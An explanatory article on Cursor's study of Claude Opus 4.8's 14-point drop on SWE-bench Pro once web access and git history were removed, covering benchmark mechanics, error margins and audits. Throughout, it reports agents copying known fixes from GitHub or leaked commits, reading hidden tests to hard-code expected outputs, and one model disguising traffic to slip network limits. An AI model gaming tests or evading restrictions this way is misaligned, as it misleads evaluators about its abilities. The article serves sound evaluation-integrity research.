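# Claude Opus 4.8's 14-point drop on a coding benchmark without internet access

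## The claim, its source and how coding benchmarks work

Claude Opus 4.8 is a large language model that the AI company Anthropic released in May 2026. One of its main uses is writing and repairing software. Developers compare such models by their scores on coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic grading. In July 2026, technology news sites carried the claim that the performance of Opus 4.8 falls by 14% without internet access. The figure matches an experiment by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark under ordinary conditions, but only 73.0% after Cursor restricted the internet connection and deleted the record of past changes to the code. The model could use either the internet or that record to find solutions that human programmers had already written.

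### From Cursor's study to the headline

AInauten News' *AI Benchmarks* (2026), an item on a German and English news aggregator, carried the claim on July 9 in its headline, "Opus 4.8 Performance Falls 14% Without Internet Access". The item summarizes an article from the technology news site Geeky Gadgets and lists it under the same headline. That article summarized an explainer on AI benchmarks by the software company Better Stack.

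AInauten News summarized the article three times, with an important difference in what Opus 4.8 could not access. In the first summary, the model loses 14% when both web access and "historical code repositories" are gone. A later summary mentions only the missing internet access, as the headline does, and adds that OpenAI's GPT models show smaller declines. The remaining summary includes a warning that the article relays an argument by Better Stack and presents no full primary study. These summaries are the only record of what the article and the explainer contained, so it remains uncertain whether Better Stack credited Cursor.

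No experiment by Better Stack has been found, and nothing in the summaries points to one. The test details they give all fit a study by Naman Jain of Cursor. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports the fall from 87.1% to 73.0%, or 14.1 percentage points. Jain removed the same two things, web access and repository history, and also found generally smaller gaps for GPT models. Other parts of the Geeky Gadgets article do not appear in his study, including a claim about an older model, Qwen 2.5, and a recommendation of a private dataset named Frontier Code. This suggests that Better Stack was surveying findings from several sources.

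The timing fits as well. Cursor's page has no date, but DoNews (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that the study was published on June 25, two weeks before the AInauten News items. According to a disclaimer on the DoNews page, an AI model generated the text, so the date could be wrong. But the item went online on June 26 and already included both of Cursor's scores, so the study must have been published by then.

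### The two companies

Better Stack sells monitoring software, which checks whether a website is running, collects server logs and alerts an engineer when something breaks. Its main business does not depend on how well Opus 4.8 scores on a coding benchmark.

Cursor competes with Anthropic. Its parent company, Anysphere, sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent that writes and changes code on request. Cursor has long let customers choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic, but it also trains its own model, Composer 2.5. DeepLearning.AI, in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, describes Composer 2.5 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of their price. About a week before the study appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX, which had merged with the AI company xAI in February, would buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX wanted a coding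 agent that could compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The purchase took effect on August 14, according to the business news site Verdict.

Cursor, the company that measured the drop in Anthropic's score, was a competitor of Anthropic and was about to become part of a larger one. This is a reason to read the study carefully, though the results do not flatter Cursor. Its own model, Composer 2.5, lost more than Opus 4.8 did when Jain closed the same channels, and Jain writes that Cursor does not treat its own ordinary SWE-bench Pro score as reliable. Cursor also has a less obvious interest in the remedy, because Jain prefers benchmarks built from code that is not public and gives Cursor's own CursorBench as the example. Other groups can repeat the measurement themselves, since the SWE-bench Pro tasks are openly available.

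### How a coding benchmark works

Where the tasks come from helps explain why an internet connection could raise scores so much. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder of files with a record of their earlier versions. Most projects keep this record with a program named git. A commit is one recorded set of changes to the files, stored with its date, author and a short description. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project, which other developers discuss and then either merge or reject. On GitHub, a website that hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, anyone can open an old pull request in a public project and see which lines it changed.

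This public record is convenient for testing programming ability. When developers merge a pull request that fixes a bug, they leave behind a description of the problem, the faulty code from before the fix, a working solution and often new tests. A test is a short program that runs part of the code and checks the result against the expected one. A benchmark builder can restore the repository to its state just before the fix, give a model the description and ask it to fix the bug.

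In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago introduced SWE-bench, which applied this idea systematically. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. For each one, the developers' original fix serves as the reference solution, known as the gold patch.

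The same comparison of before and after supplies the grading rule, which uses two groups of tests:

- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference fix is in place. They check that the bug is gone.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests succeed both before and after the reference fix. They check that the repair has not broken anything else.

A solution gets credit only if it passes every test in both groups. The model does not see these tests, which are usually called hidden tests. The grading program never compares the model's code with the reference fix, which is sensible because most bugs have more than one good repair and a benchmark should accept them all. But it also means that a copy of the reference fix earns the same credit as a repair the model worked out itself.

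Current models take these tests as agents, which means they work in steps, running commands and editing files until they have finished a task. The model itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, ordinary software that gives it tools, runs its commands and controls what it can access. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including every message, command and output.

### One task from start to grade

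The projects in SWE-bench Pro include qutebrowser, a web browser written in Python. Suppose a user reported that qutebrowser crashes while saving a file with a very long name, and the developers merged a pull request that shortens such names. The bug is invented, but the example follows the benchmark's procedure.

The builders find the commit just before the repair. They package that version of the code in a container image, a self-contained copy of a computer system with all the libraries that the browser needs, so that every model starts from the same state. Next they prepare the problem statement. Real bug reports are often vague, and hidden tests can require details that no report mentions, such as the name of a new function. For SWE-bench Pro, human annotators rewrote the original descriptions and added a list of requirements. Where the tests call a specific function or class, the statement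 also gives its name and the form of its inputs and outputs.

The harness then starts the container and passes the problem statement to the model. The model might reply with a command to search for the code that handles downloads. The harness runs the command and returns the output, and the model replies with its next command. Over many rounds, the agent may reproduce the crash, open the relevant files, change some lines and run the tests that came with the old code. When the agent stops, the harness saves the changes as a patch, a file that lists which lines to add and delete.

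After the agent finishes, a scoring program applies its patch to the code, adds the hidden tests and runs them. In the invented example, the fail-to-pass tests would save files with long names and check that the browser keeps running, while the pass-to-pass tests would cover ordinary downloads and other existing behavior. If a single required test fails, the task counts as unsolved. The final score is the percentage of tasks solved, so each of the 731 tasks is worth about 0.14 percentage points.

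The scoring program does not check how the agent produced the patch. The real fix is still on GitHub, in the merged pull request, where anyone with internet access can read it. It may also be in the container, if the builders restored the files to an earlier version but left later commits in the copy of the repository's history. Whether an agent can reach either copy of the fix depends on how the builders prepared the container and what the harness allows, neither of which can be determined from a published score alone.

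### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench went through two major revisions before Cursor's experiment, both in response to doubts about what its scores meant. The first revision addressed flawed tasks, some of which had descriptions too vague to solve or tests that rejected correct repairs. In 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators and hired software developers to screen the tasks and produce SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that the reviewers considered fair. For more than a year, its scores were the coding results that AI companies were most likely to quote when they announced a new model.

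The second doubt was that models might have seen the answers in training, because the tasks and their solutions had been on the public web for years. OpenAI concluded in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that rising scores increasingly reflected how much a model had encountered the benchmark during training. The company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed. It later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken too.

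The data company Scale AI had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public set | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone |
| Held-out set | 858 | 12 open-source projects | Scale AI only |
| Commercial set | 276 | 18 private codebases of startups | Scale AI only |

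Published SWE-bench Pro scores usually refer to the public set. Cursor's study appears to use this set too, since Jain examined 731 Opus 4.8 trajectories, one for each public task. Jain also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, which applies the original SWE-bench method to projects in nine programming languages.

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder than its predecessors. The average reference fix changes about 107 lines across four files, whereas many SWE-bench Verified tasks need only a few lines in one file. At its release, the strongest models solved less than a quarter of the public set. A score of 87.1% about nine months later therefore looked like very fast progress, and it matters how much of it came from better programming.

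Scale AI also tried to keep the answers out of the models' training data. For the 731 public tasks, it chose projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. It hoped AI companies would avoid training on such code for legal reasons. The commercial set uses private codebases for the same purpose. But a copyleft license doesn't stop an agent from opening a project's GitHub page during a test, so whoever set up the harness determined what the agent could look up.

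### Claude Opus 4.8

Opus is Anthropic's line of large, capable Claude models. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) dates the release of Opus 4.8 to May 28, 2026, six weeks after Opus 4.7. Cursor published its study four weeks later, so both the study and the July headline were about the newest Opus model at the time. Anthropic then released Opus 5 on July 24 and Opus 5.5 on September 22.

Opus 4.8's score also depends on its effort setting, which users can choose. The setting controls how much text the model generates to reason through a problem before and between its actions. Higher settings tend to give better answers but take longer and cost more. Anthropic made "high" the default and considers it the best overall balance. Cursor's figures of 87.1% and 73.0% are for "max", the top setting in its study and two levels above the default.

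## Cursor's experiment and what "14%" means

Jain ran SWE-bench Pro under two conditions. In the *standard harness*, an agent could reach the public web and read any repository history that came with the task. The *strict harness* removed the history and blocked nearly all network access. The tasks stayed the same, so the difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much the extra access raised the score.

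### The two harnesses

Git keeps a project's past commits in a hidden folder named .git. Before the agent starts work, the strict harness deletes this folder and creates a new one with a single commit, a snapshot of the code at the start of the task. The agent can still use git to track its own edits, but it finds no other versions of the project there. After the agent stops, the harness restores the original history so that the tests run as usual. Some projects need that history to build correctly, for example because their build tools read the version number from it.

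The strict harness also blocks all network connections except those to a fixed list of package registries, which are public servers from which programmers download software libraries, such as PyPI for Python. The agent reaches them through a proxy, a server that passes requests along. Without this access, an agent might fail a task only because it could not install a missing library.

Opus 4.8 therefore still had some internet access, which could in principle lead it to an answer. Registries distribute finished versions of many open-source programs, including qutebrowser, and any version released after a repair contains the repaired code. Jain calls the proxy a best-effort control and does not mention whether it blocked later versions of the projects under test. If agents found fixes this way, the strict score is too high and the measured gap is too small. Agents sometimes try to get around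 network restrictions to reach such servers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of the benchmark, describes a run in which a Gemini model disguised a request to a Go package server as traffic to the model's own address. The network rules blocked the request, though it may have been for an ordinary library.

Other evaluators have closed the same channels in different ways. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, treats the history almost the same way, but its harness blocks only five GitHub domains. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes a setup for the older benchmark with no network access. The agent in that setup keeps every commit from before the bug report.

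| Evaluator | History available to the agent | Network available to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor (strict harness) | One new commit | Listed package registries |
| CAIS | One new commit | Everything except five GitHub domains |
| Epoch AI | Commits from before the bug report | None |
| Dan and colleagues | No commit with the fix | Only the server that runs the model |

Epoch AI's approach keeps the old commits that Cursor's removes. Programmers often read old commits to learn when and why a line of code changed, and an agent can do the same without seeing the answer. In the strict harness, Opus 4.8 lost this legitimate help and online documentation, along with the reference fix and the merged pull request. Some of the drop may therefore come from tasks on which the agent never looked up a fix.

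### The scores

Jain published exact SWE-bench Pro scores for two models and only the size of the gap for a third, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 16.2% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published | Not published | Under 1 | Unknown |

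Opus 4.6 works as a rough control. If the strict harness had broken many tasks, for instance by preventing the agent from installing libraries, the older model should have lost points too, but its score barely moved. CAIS's results support this. With GitHub blocked and the history hidden, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, slightly more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported from its own tests. Broken tasks are therefore unlikely to explain much of Opus 4.8's 14.1-point fall. However, the comparison cannot rule out that Opus 4.8 makes better use of documentation than Opus 4.6 and so lost more points without it.

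### Points and percent

The "14%" in the headline is a drop of 14.1 percentage points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. A fall of 14% would normally mean that Opus 4.8 lost 14% of its original score, which would have left it at 74.9%. It lost 16.2% of that score (14.1/87.1).

Opus 4.8 solved about 637 of the 731 tasks in the standard harness and about 534 in the strict one, a net loss of roughly 103. Its failure rate slightly more than doubled, from 12.9% to 27.0%. The difference in points is what someone needs to compare models on a leaderboard, but the doubling of failures matters more to someone who has to find and redo the agent's failed work.

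### Why there is no figure for the internet alone

Jain blocked web access and removed the repository history at the same time, but the headline attributes the whole drop to missing internet access. Separating the two effects would take two more test conditions, one with only the web blocked and one with only the history removed.

Even then, the two separate drops might not add up to 14.1 points, because one channel can replace the other. Suppose an agent can solve a task only by finding the reference fix, which is available both on GitHub and in the repository's later commits. The agent can still solve the task if either channel is closed, but not if both are, so the task adds to the combined drop without adding to either separate one.

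The web probably accounts for most of the drop. Jain's audit of the standard runs classified 63% of the successful ones as retrieving the fix, and it found web lookups far more often than searches through the history. But the audit did not measure how much each method added to the score.

Dan and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of network access alone. They found that a frontier model, which they do not name, had copied reference fixes verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 make up 15.6% of the benchmark, which is close to Cursor's gap, but the two figures are not equivalent. The model may not have been Opus 4.8, and Dan and colleagues do not say whether it could still read the repository history. Their figure also leaves out any tasks that the model failed at first but solved with GitHub blocked,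 which would make the net loss smaller.

### How much of the gap could be chance

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A different set of 731 similar problems would also have given a somewhat different score.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both. If an agent solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For Opus 4.8 the calculation is:

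- Standard harness: √(0.871 × 0.129 / 731) = 1.24 points
- Strict harness: √(0.730 × 0.270 / 731) = 1.64 points
- Difference, treating the runs as independent: √(1.24² + 1.64²) = 2.06 points

Multiplying the last figure by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, which puts the gap for Opus 4.8 between 10 and 18 points. The 14.1-point drop is almost seven standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain all of it.

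The smaller comparisons are less certain. At a score near 55%, the same formula gives Opus 4.6 a margin of error of about 5 points, so its gap of under 1 point is compatible with a real loss of several points. Composer 2.5 lost 6.6 points more than Opus 4.8, which only just exceeds the margin of error of about 6.3 points for that difference.

These margins are probably too wide, because the calculation treats the two runs as independent, though both used the same tasks. If they were independent, Opus 4.8's 73% success rate in the strict harness would also apply to the 94 tasks it had failed with the web and history open, and it would have solved about 69 of them. This is implausible, since a task the agent fails under easier conditions is usually hard or has faulty tests, and the agent will probably fail it again.

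A paired comparison avoids this problem by matching each task's results in the two conditions. Let *b* be the number of tasks that Opus 4.8 solved only in the standard harness, and *c* the number it solved only in the strict one. The gap is (*b* − *c*)/731, and its standard error is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/731)/731. The published scores give a *b* − *c* of about 103, but not *b* or *c* separately. The margin of error shrinks from 4 points to 2.5 if *c* is zero, or to 3.3 if *c* is 30.

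*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a way to estimate the paired error without task-level data. It compares many pairs of models and finds that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about as large as that of a single score. For Opus 4.8, this again gives a margin of about 3 points.

Repeated runs would show directly how much luck affects the scores. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs each of several agents on SWE-bench Verified. The difference between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Those agents used weaker models than Opus 4.8, but even the largest difference is less than half of Cursor's 14-point gap.

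However, the 731 tasks come from only 11 projects, and a fix may be easier to find for some projects than for others. If so, results within a project tend to be similar, and the benchmark provides less independent evidence than 731 unrelated tasks would. Miller found that accounting for such groups can make the standard error up to three times as large on some benchmarks. The margin of about 4 points is therefore more reliable for these 11 projects than for open-source software in general.

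### The study's caveats

Jain describes the gap as a proxy for the combined effect of closing the two channels. The gap doesn't measure how often agents looked up answers, because an agent can copy a fix for a bug it could have repaired anyway. For example, Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE coding benchmark, judged that Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed, according to a May 2026 VentureBeat report. Yet the model lost less than 1 point in Cursor's strict harness. The two companies used different setups, which may explain part of the contrast. But if both results are roughly right, Opus 4.6 looked up many fixes that it could have written itself.

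The size of the gap also depends on the prompt, the instructions the agent receives with each task. Jain notes in a footnote that the model tried to find the fix more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. A different prompt could therefore produce a gap other than 14.1 points, even with the same model and tasks.

Jain mentions in another footnote that SWE-bench's maintainers had already removed later commits from their container images, with further cleanup in early 2026, but Cursor's copies were older than the repair. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a switch to the repaired images because of the same flaw. However, SWE-bench Pro has its own images, and Dan and colleagues list a separate leak of later commits there, so this repair would not necessarily have changed the SWE-bench Pro result.

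Jain does not discuss flawed tasks, which may also explain part of the drop. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, based on an automated review that flagged 200 tasks and a human review that identified 249. In some of these tasks, the hidden tests check for details that the problem statement never mentions, so a correct repair can fail while a copy of the reference fix passes. Without access to the fixes, Opus 4.8 may have failed some of these tasks even though it had repaired the bug, so the strict score of 73.0% could understate how many bugs it can fix.

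### What Cursor did not publish

Jain's article gives no task-by-task results, so nobody outside Cursor can do the paired comparison or check which tasks changed. It also gives no results with only one channel closed, no error margins, no full prompts and no list of permitted registries. Without that list, it is hard to judge whether the model could still access later versions of the tested projects.

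The number of runs is unclear too. Jain's auditor examined 731 Opus 4.8 runs, which suggests one attempt per task in the standard harness. The strict score of 73.0% does not quite fit, since 533 solved tasks out of 731 would round to 72.9% and 534 to 73.1%. It could be an average over several runs, a result on slightly fewer tasks or a small rounding error. If it is an average, the margin of error is somewhat smaller than the one calculated above.

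### Cursor's interests

SpaceX, another competitor of Anthropic, announced in April that it had the right to buy Cursor, according to WTOP (2026). The study appeared about two months later. A lower score for Opus 4.8 could have helped both companies.

However, Opus 4.8 led Composer 2.5 by 12.4 points in the standard harness and by 19.0 in the strict one. If the strict test is more trustworthy, Anthropic's model is further ahead of Cursor's than the standard scores suggest.

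The study also cast doubt on a score that had helped to promote Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* cited the model's 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual as evidence that it could keep up with more expensive competitors. In Jain's strict harness, Composer 2.5 scored only 71.6% on that benchmark. Cursor's interest in promoting CursorBench is a better explanation for publishing the lower score than a wish to make Anthropic look bad.

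## How agents find the finished fix

Cursor's strict harness kept agents from looking for the reference fix on the public web or in the repository's own history. Jain calls these two methods upstream lookup and git-history mining, respectively. An agent has to recognize which project it is working on and then find the change that fixed the bug, and both steps are fairly easy when the benchmark is built from open-source code.

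### Looking up the fix on the web

An agent working on a SWE-bench Pro task can identify the "upstream" project, the original that the task's code was copied from. The container holds the project's real files, usually with its name and documentation, and the problem statement describes the bug in enough detail to serve as a search query.

In the invented qutebrowser task, an agent could search the project's pull requests for crashes with long file names and copy the edits from the merged one. It could also download the current version of the faulty file, which already contains the fix.

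Agents vary this pattern in real runs. In an example from Jain's article, Opus 4.8 was working on Apache Druid, a database program, and asked GitHub which files the merged pull request had changed. GitHub's response also contained the changed lines, but Opus 4.8 kept only the file names and then reproduced the fix. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes an agent that searched GitHub for the exact wording of an issue.

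Agents can also get the repaired code without visiting the project's page, by installing a newer version of the project with a package manager, a program that downloads software libraries. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that some agents did this. Cursor's strict harness may not have blocked this method.

### Finding the fix in the repository's history

History mining depends on how git stores old versions. Suppose the qutebrowser repository contained only three commits:

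- **Commit A** adds file downloads, including the bug that crashes the browser when a file name is too long.
- **Commit B** redesigns the settings page. The bug is still there, so the benchmark builders choose B as the starting point of the task.
- **Commit C** shortens long file names, which fixes the crash.

Each commit is a snapshot of the whole project and records which commit came before it. C therefore points back to B, and B points back to A, but no commit points to a later one. Git also has movable labels, called references, that mark particular commits. The label for the main branch marks the newest commit, C.

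To prepare the task, the builders copy the repository and rewind it to B. Git restores the files as they were at B and moves the branch label from C to B. C then seems to have disappeared, because git starts at the label and works backward when it lists the branch's history, so it shows only B and A.

But moving a label never deletes a commit. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that C stays in git's storage until a cleanup step called pruning removes it. By default, git prunes a commit only if it is older than a grace period and no label or record of past label positions leads to it. To delete C right away, a builder has to remove every label and record that leads to it, then run pruning with no grace period.

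If the builder skips these steps, an agent has several ways to reach C. Another label, such as the tag for a later release of qutebrowser, may still mark it, or the record of past label positions may lead to it. Even without either, git can list stored commits that have no label, a feature that programmers use to recover lost work. Once the agent has found C, git can display the changes or apply them to the code automatically. In a run that Jain describes, Composer 2.5 found the fixing commit, read the changes and applied them.

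Epoch AI warned of this weakness in 2025, in a post about SWE-bench's container images. The scripts that built the images downloaded a project's full history, reset it to an earlier commit and removed the link to GitHub, but did not delete the later commits. Epoch AI noted that a model might reach them through release tags or as unlabeled commits. It thought this was unlikely to be a problem with the models of the time but could become one.

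### How the leak came to light

In September 2025, a user named jacobkahn reported the fault to SWE-bench's maintainers in GitHub issue 465, "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation". The maintainers began repairing the container images with pull request 471.

The leak could affect training as well as testing. Developers often train coding agents on similar tasks and reward them when the tests pass. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* describes an experiment that trained the model Qwen3-32B in containers that still had the later commits. The model tended to earn its rewards by looking at those commits. An agent that learns to do this in training may also do it on a benchmark.

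The repair also missed some projects. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of agent harnesses, found that its image-building code removed later commits from Python projects but not from those in other languages, so the containers for SWE-bench Multilingual still held the fixes. After the researchers removed the leftover commits, none of the eight models scored higher, and Opus 4.7 lost the most, 8.0 percentage points. Unlike Cursor's experiment, this one changed only the history, so it estimates the effect of history mining alone. However, the researchers ran each model only once per condition.

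SWE-bench Pro had the same fault. Dan and colleagues record that one user reported it in 2025 as issue 7, "Repo state leakage", and another in 2026 as issue 93, "Git reward hacking in SWE-Bench Pro OSS". In its own runs, CAIS saw agents use both the history and the web. It found that the original setup only rewound the repository and removed nothing from its history.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the leaked history raised SWE-bench Pro scores by as much as 6.9 points. Opus 4.6 scored 57.45% with the later commits available and 50.58% without them. This is hard to reconcile with Cursor's result, in which the same model lost less than 1 point even though Jain also blocked web access.

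The prompts may explain part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to act more by giving them a target, such as making at least 50 tool calls (single actions, like running a command). That kind of target could encourage agents to search for the fix, as the instruction to keep working did in Jain's runs. If so, the small gap for Opus 4.6 in Cursor's study partly reflects the instructions it received.

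Developers already knew this weakness well when Cursor published its study in June 2026. A month earlier, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, had reported that in the official versions of all four agent benchmarks the company used, agents could find solutions through leaked history or a web search. Poolside removed the leaked history from its copies and sent the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers.

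An agent with web access can still find the fix after later commits are removed from the repository's history. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of OpenSWE, another collection of coding tasks, with those commits removed. In 24 of 66 sessions, agents fetched the repository or the pull request's changes from GitHub.

### What Cursor's audit found

Jain's audit measured how often Opus 4.8 used each channel. Another AI agent read 731 Opus 4.8 trajectories at the "max" effort setting and judged whether the model had retrieved the known answer. This auditor saw the problem statement and the full trajectory but not whether the patch had passed the hidden tests, so a passing result could not influence its judgment.

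Jain reports the results as shares of two different totals. The approximate counts below assume that the audited runs produced the 87.1% score, which would mean about 637 of them succeeded.

| Finding | Share | Out of | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream lookup | 57% | All 731 runs | 417 |
| History mining | 9% | All 731 runs | 66 |
| Fix retrieved rather than derived | 63% | About 637 successful runs | 401 |

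The 57% and 9% include failed runs, while the 63% does not. Adding the 57% and 9% does not give the share of runs in which an agent retrieved a fix, because an agent can search both the web and the history in the same run.

Finding the fix also seems not to have guaranteed a pass. The auditor saw upstream lookup in about 417 runs, but only about 401 successful runs involved a retrieved fix of any kind. Even allowing for rounding, roughly ten or more runs with a lookup must have failed. The agent may have copied the fix incorrectly, the tests may have been faulty, or the auditor may have misjudged some runs.

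Web lookups were about six times as common as history mining in Cursor's runs, but this ratio depends on the setup. In *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, Rajendhran audited a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from its own code. Agents retrieved the known solution in 49 of 339 runs. They used GitHub's search or its command-line tools in only 12 of those 49, and in the rest they used git to read the stored history or download more of it.

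### How reliable the auditor was

Jain does not name the model behind the auditor, give its error rate, or mention any human check of its judgments. Similar tools have made mistakes, so the percentages are best read as estimates.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, built its own reviewer for agent transcripts. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that early versions sometimes flagged legitimate solutions, and that the reviewer models became more reliable once they had the intended solution and examples of what not to flag. CAISI also combines the judgments of several models, because a single reviewer occasionally misses cheating or flags a legitimate solution. Jain describes only one auditor and does not mention giving it the reference fix.

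History mining is particularly easy to misjudge because reading old commits is a normal part of debugging, and a list of commits can include ones from before and after the starting point. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper about training a small coding model, warns in its instructions for an AI judge of agent runs that confusing past commits with future ones is the most common cause of false accusations. Gui counts even a routine look through the full history as honest work, unless the agent is specifically looking for the future fix.

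In Superconductor's audit, all 339 agents ran git commands, but Rajendhran found that only 49 retrieved the solution. Flagging every agent that used git would have overcounted these cases by a factor of about seven.

Web lookups leave clearer evidence because the trajectory contains both the request for a particular pull request or file and the text that came back. Jain's 57% is therefore probably more reliable than the 9%. Still, an agent might write its own fix and open the pull request only to check it, and the auditor would have to notice which came first.

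Dan and colleagues counted 351 verbatim copies, which provides a rough outside check on the auditor's total. The auditor's figure of 63% implies about 401 successful runs with a retrieved fix, including those that used the history or changed the fix slightly. The two counts may come from different models, but they are close enough that the auditor's figure is unlikely to be wrong by a large factor.

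### Clues that the bug has already been fixed

Some agents start with an honest attempt and search for the fix only after something suggests that it exists. Jain gives the example of a SWE-bench Multilingual task based on a 2019 bug report about jq, a program for processing data files. The container held the old jq source code that the agent had to repair, along with a different version of jq installed on the system as a finished program.

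The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but the bug did not appear. The container image was newer than the jq developers' fix, so the installed copy already worked correctly. The agent inferred that a fix existed and began to look for it. Deleting the repository's history would not remove a clue like this, because the installed program is stored elsewhere.

Difficulty can also prompt agents to search for the finished fix. Gui gave nine models 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects, with no network access and no later commits in the history. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. When the history contained nothing useful, some searched the rest of the container for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests.

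Jain also found a few runs in which agents reached the benchmark's grading material. One agent found a web page that mirrored SWE-bench and showed the hidden tests and the reference fix. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the exact error message that a test expected into its code.

Hamin and Edelman call it "solution contamination" when an agent gets information that improperly reveals the answer, and "grader gaming" when it exploits a weakness in the scoring. The mirror page is an example of solution contamination. Writing in the expected error message is closer to grader gaming, since code that produces the right message can pass a test without repairing the bug.

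### Fetching a solution or searching for hints

Jain's definition of upstream lookup covers agents that found the merged pull request or the repaired file and reproduced the fix almost word for word. An agent can also search the web for a discussion of the bug and come back with only a hint. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes these behaviors in runs by Qwen-Turbo, one of Alibaba's models, on tasks used for training:

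- *Solution artifact retrieval* means obtaining the solution itself, such as the changes in a pull request.
- *External fix lookup* means searching outside sources for information about the fix, such as the original bug report or the pull request that closed it.
- *Repository-history mining* means searching the local history to reconstruct the future fix.

| Behavior | Share of runs | Tasks solved in those runs |
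|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 59.99% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| External fix lookup | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Repository-history mining | 21.11% | 56.55% |

Runs that obtained a solution had a success rate about 12 points above average, while runs that searched for information about the fix were less than 2 points above it. This fits the idea that the text of the fix helps much more than a hint. But the comparison doesn't show how much either behavior raised the success rate. If agents search mostly when a task is hard, as Gui observed, those runs would have succeeded less often than average without searching, and the true benefit of searching would be larger than the difference in the table.

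History mining had a low success rate because the Qwen Team had already removed later commits from the repositories, which usually left the agents no fix to find there. It was still more than twice as common as in Cursor's audit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and tasks. The Qwen Team also counted searches that found nothing, while Jain describes agents that extracted the patch.

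It is not always clear whether an agent has found a solution or only a hint. In the Druid run, Opus 4.8 kept only the names of the files the developers had changed. The names showed where to make the repair but not what to write. Such a hint can be valuable in SWE-bench Pro, where fixes often span several files.

An agent that has read the whole fix does not always copy it. Rajendhran found 49 runs in which the agent had retrieved a solution. In 32 of them, the agent reused the developers' code directly, and in the other 17 it relied on the solution while writing its own version.

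## How many passes depended on the lookup

Jain's auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, yet closing both channels lowered the score by only 14.1 points. The drop depends on how often Opus 4.8 needed the fix, while the 63% also includes runs in which it copied a fix for a bug it could have repaired itself.

### A first estimate

Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks in the standard harness and about 534 in the strict one, a net loss of 103. It retrieved a fix in 401 of the standard-harness passes.

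The simplest assumption is that all 103 lost passes were among the 401 retrieved ones and that no other result changed:

| Result in the standard harness | Tasks | Assumed passes in the strict harness |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a retrieved fix | 401 | 298 |
| Passed with a derived fix | 236 | 236 |
| Failed | 94 | 0 |
| Total | 731 | 534 |

On this assumption, 103 of the 401 retrieved passes (about 26%) depended on retrieval, and Opus 4.8 could have solved the other 298 tasks (74%) without the fix. That rate is close to the 72% of the remaining 330 tasks that it solved without a retrieved fix. If the assumption is right, its lookups were not limited to the hardest tasks.

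Counting every retrieved pass as a failure would leave only the 236 derived passes, or 32% of the benchmark, although Opus 4.8 solved 73.0% with the channels closed. Some evaluators use a similar rule. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) failed any successful run that used git's commands for listing or displaying commits, if the agent's access to the history could not be switched off. The rule discourages lookups, but it understates how many bugs an agent can fix.

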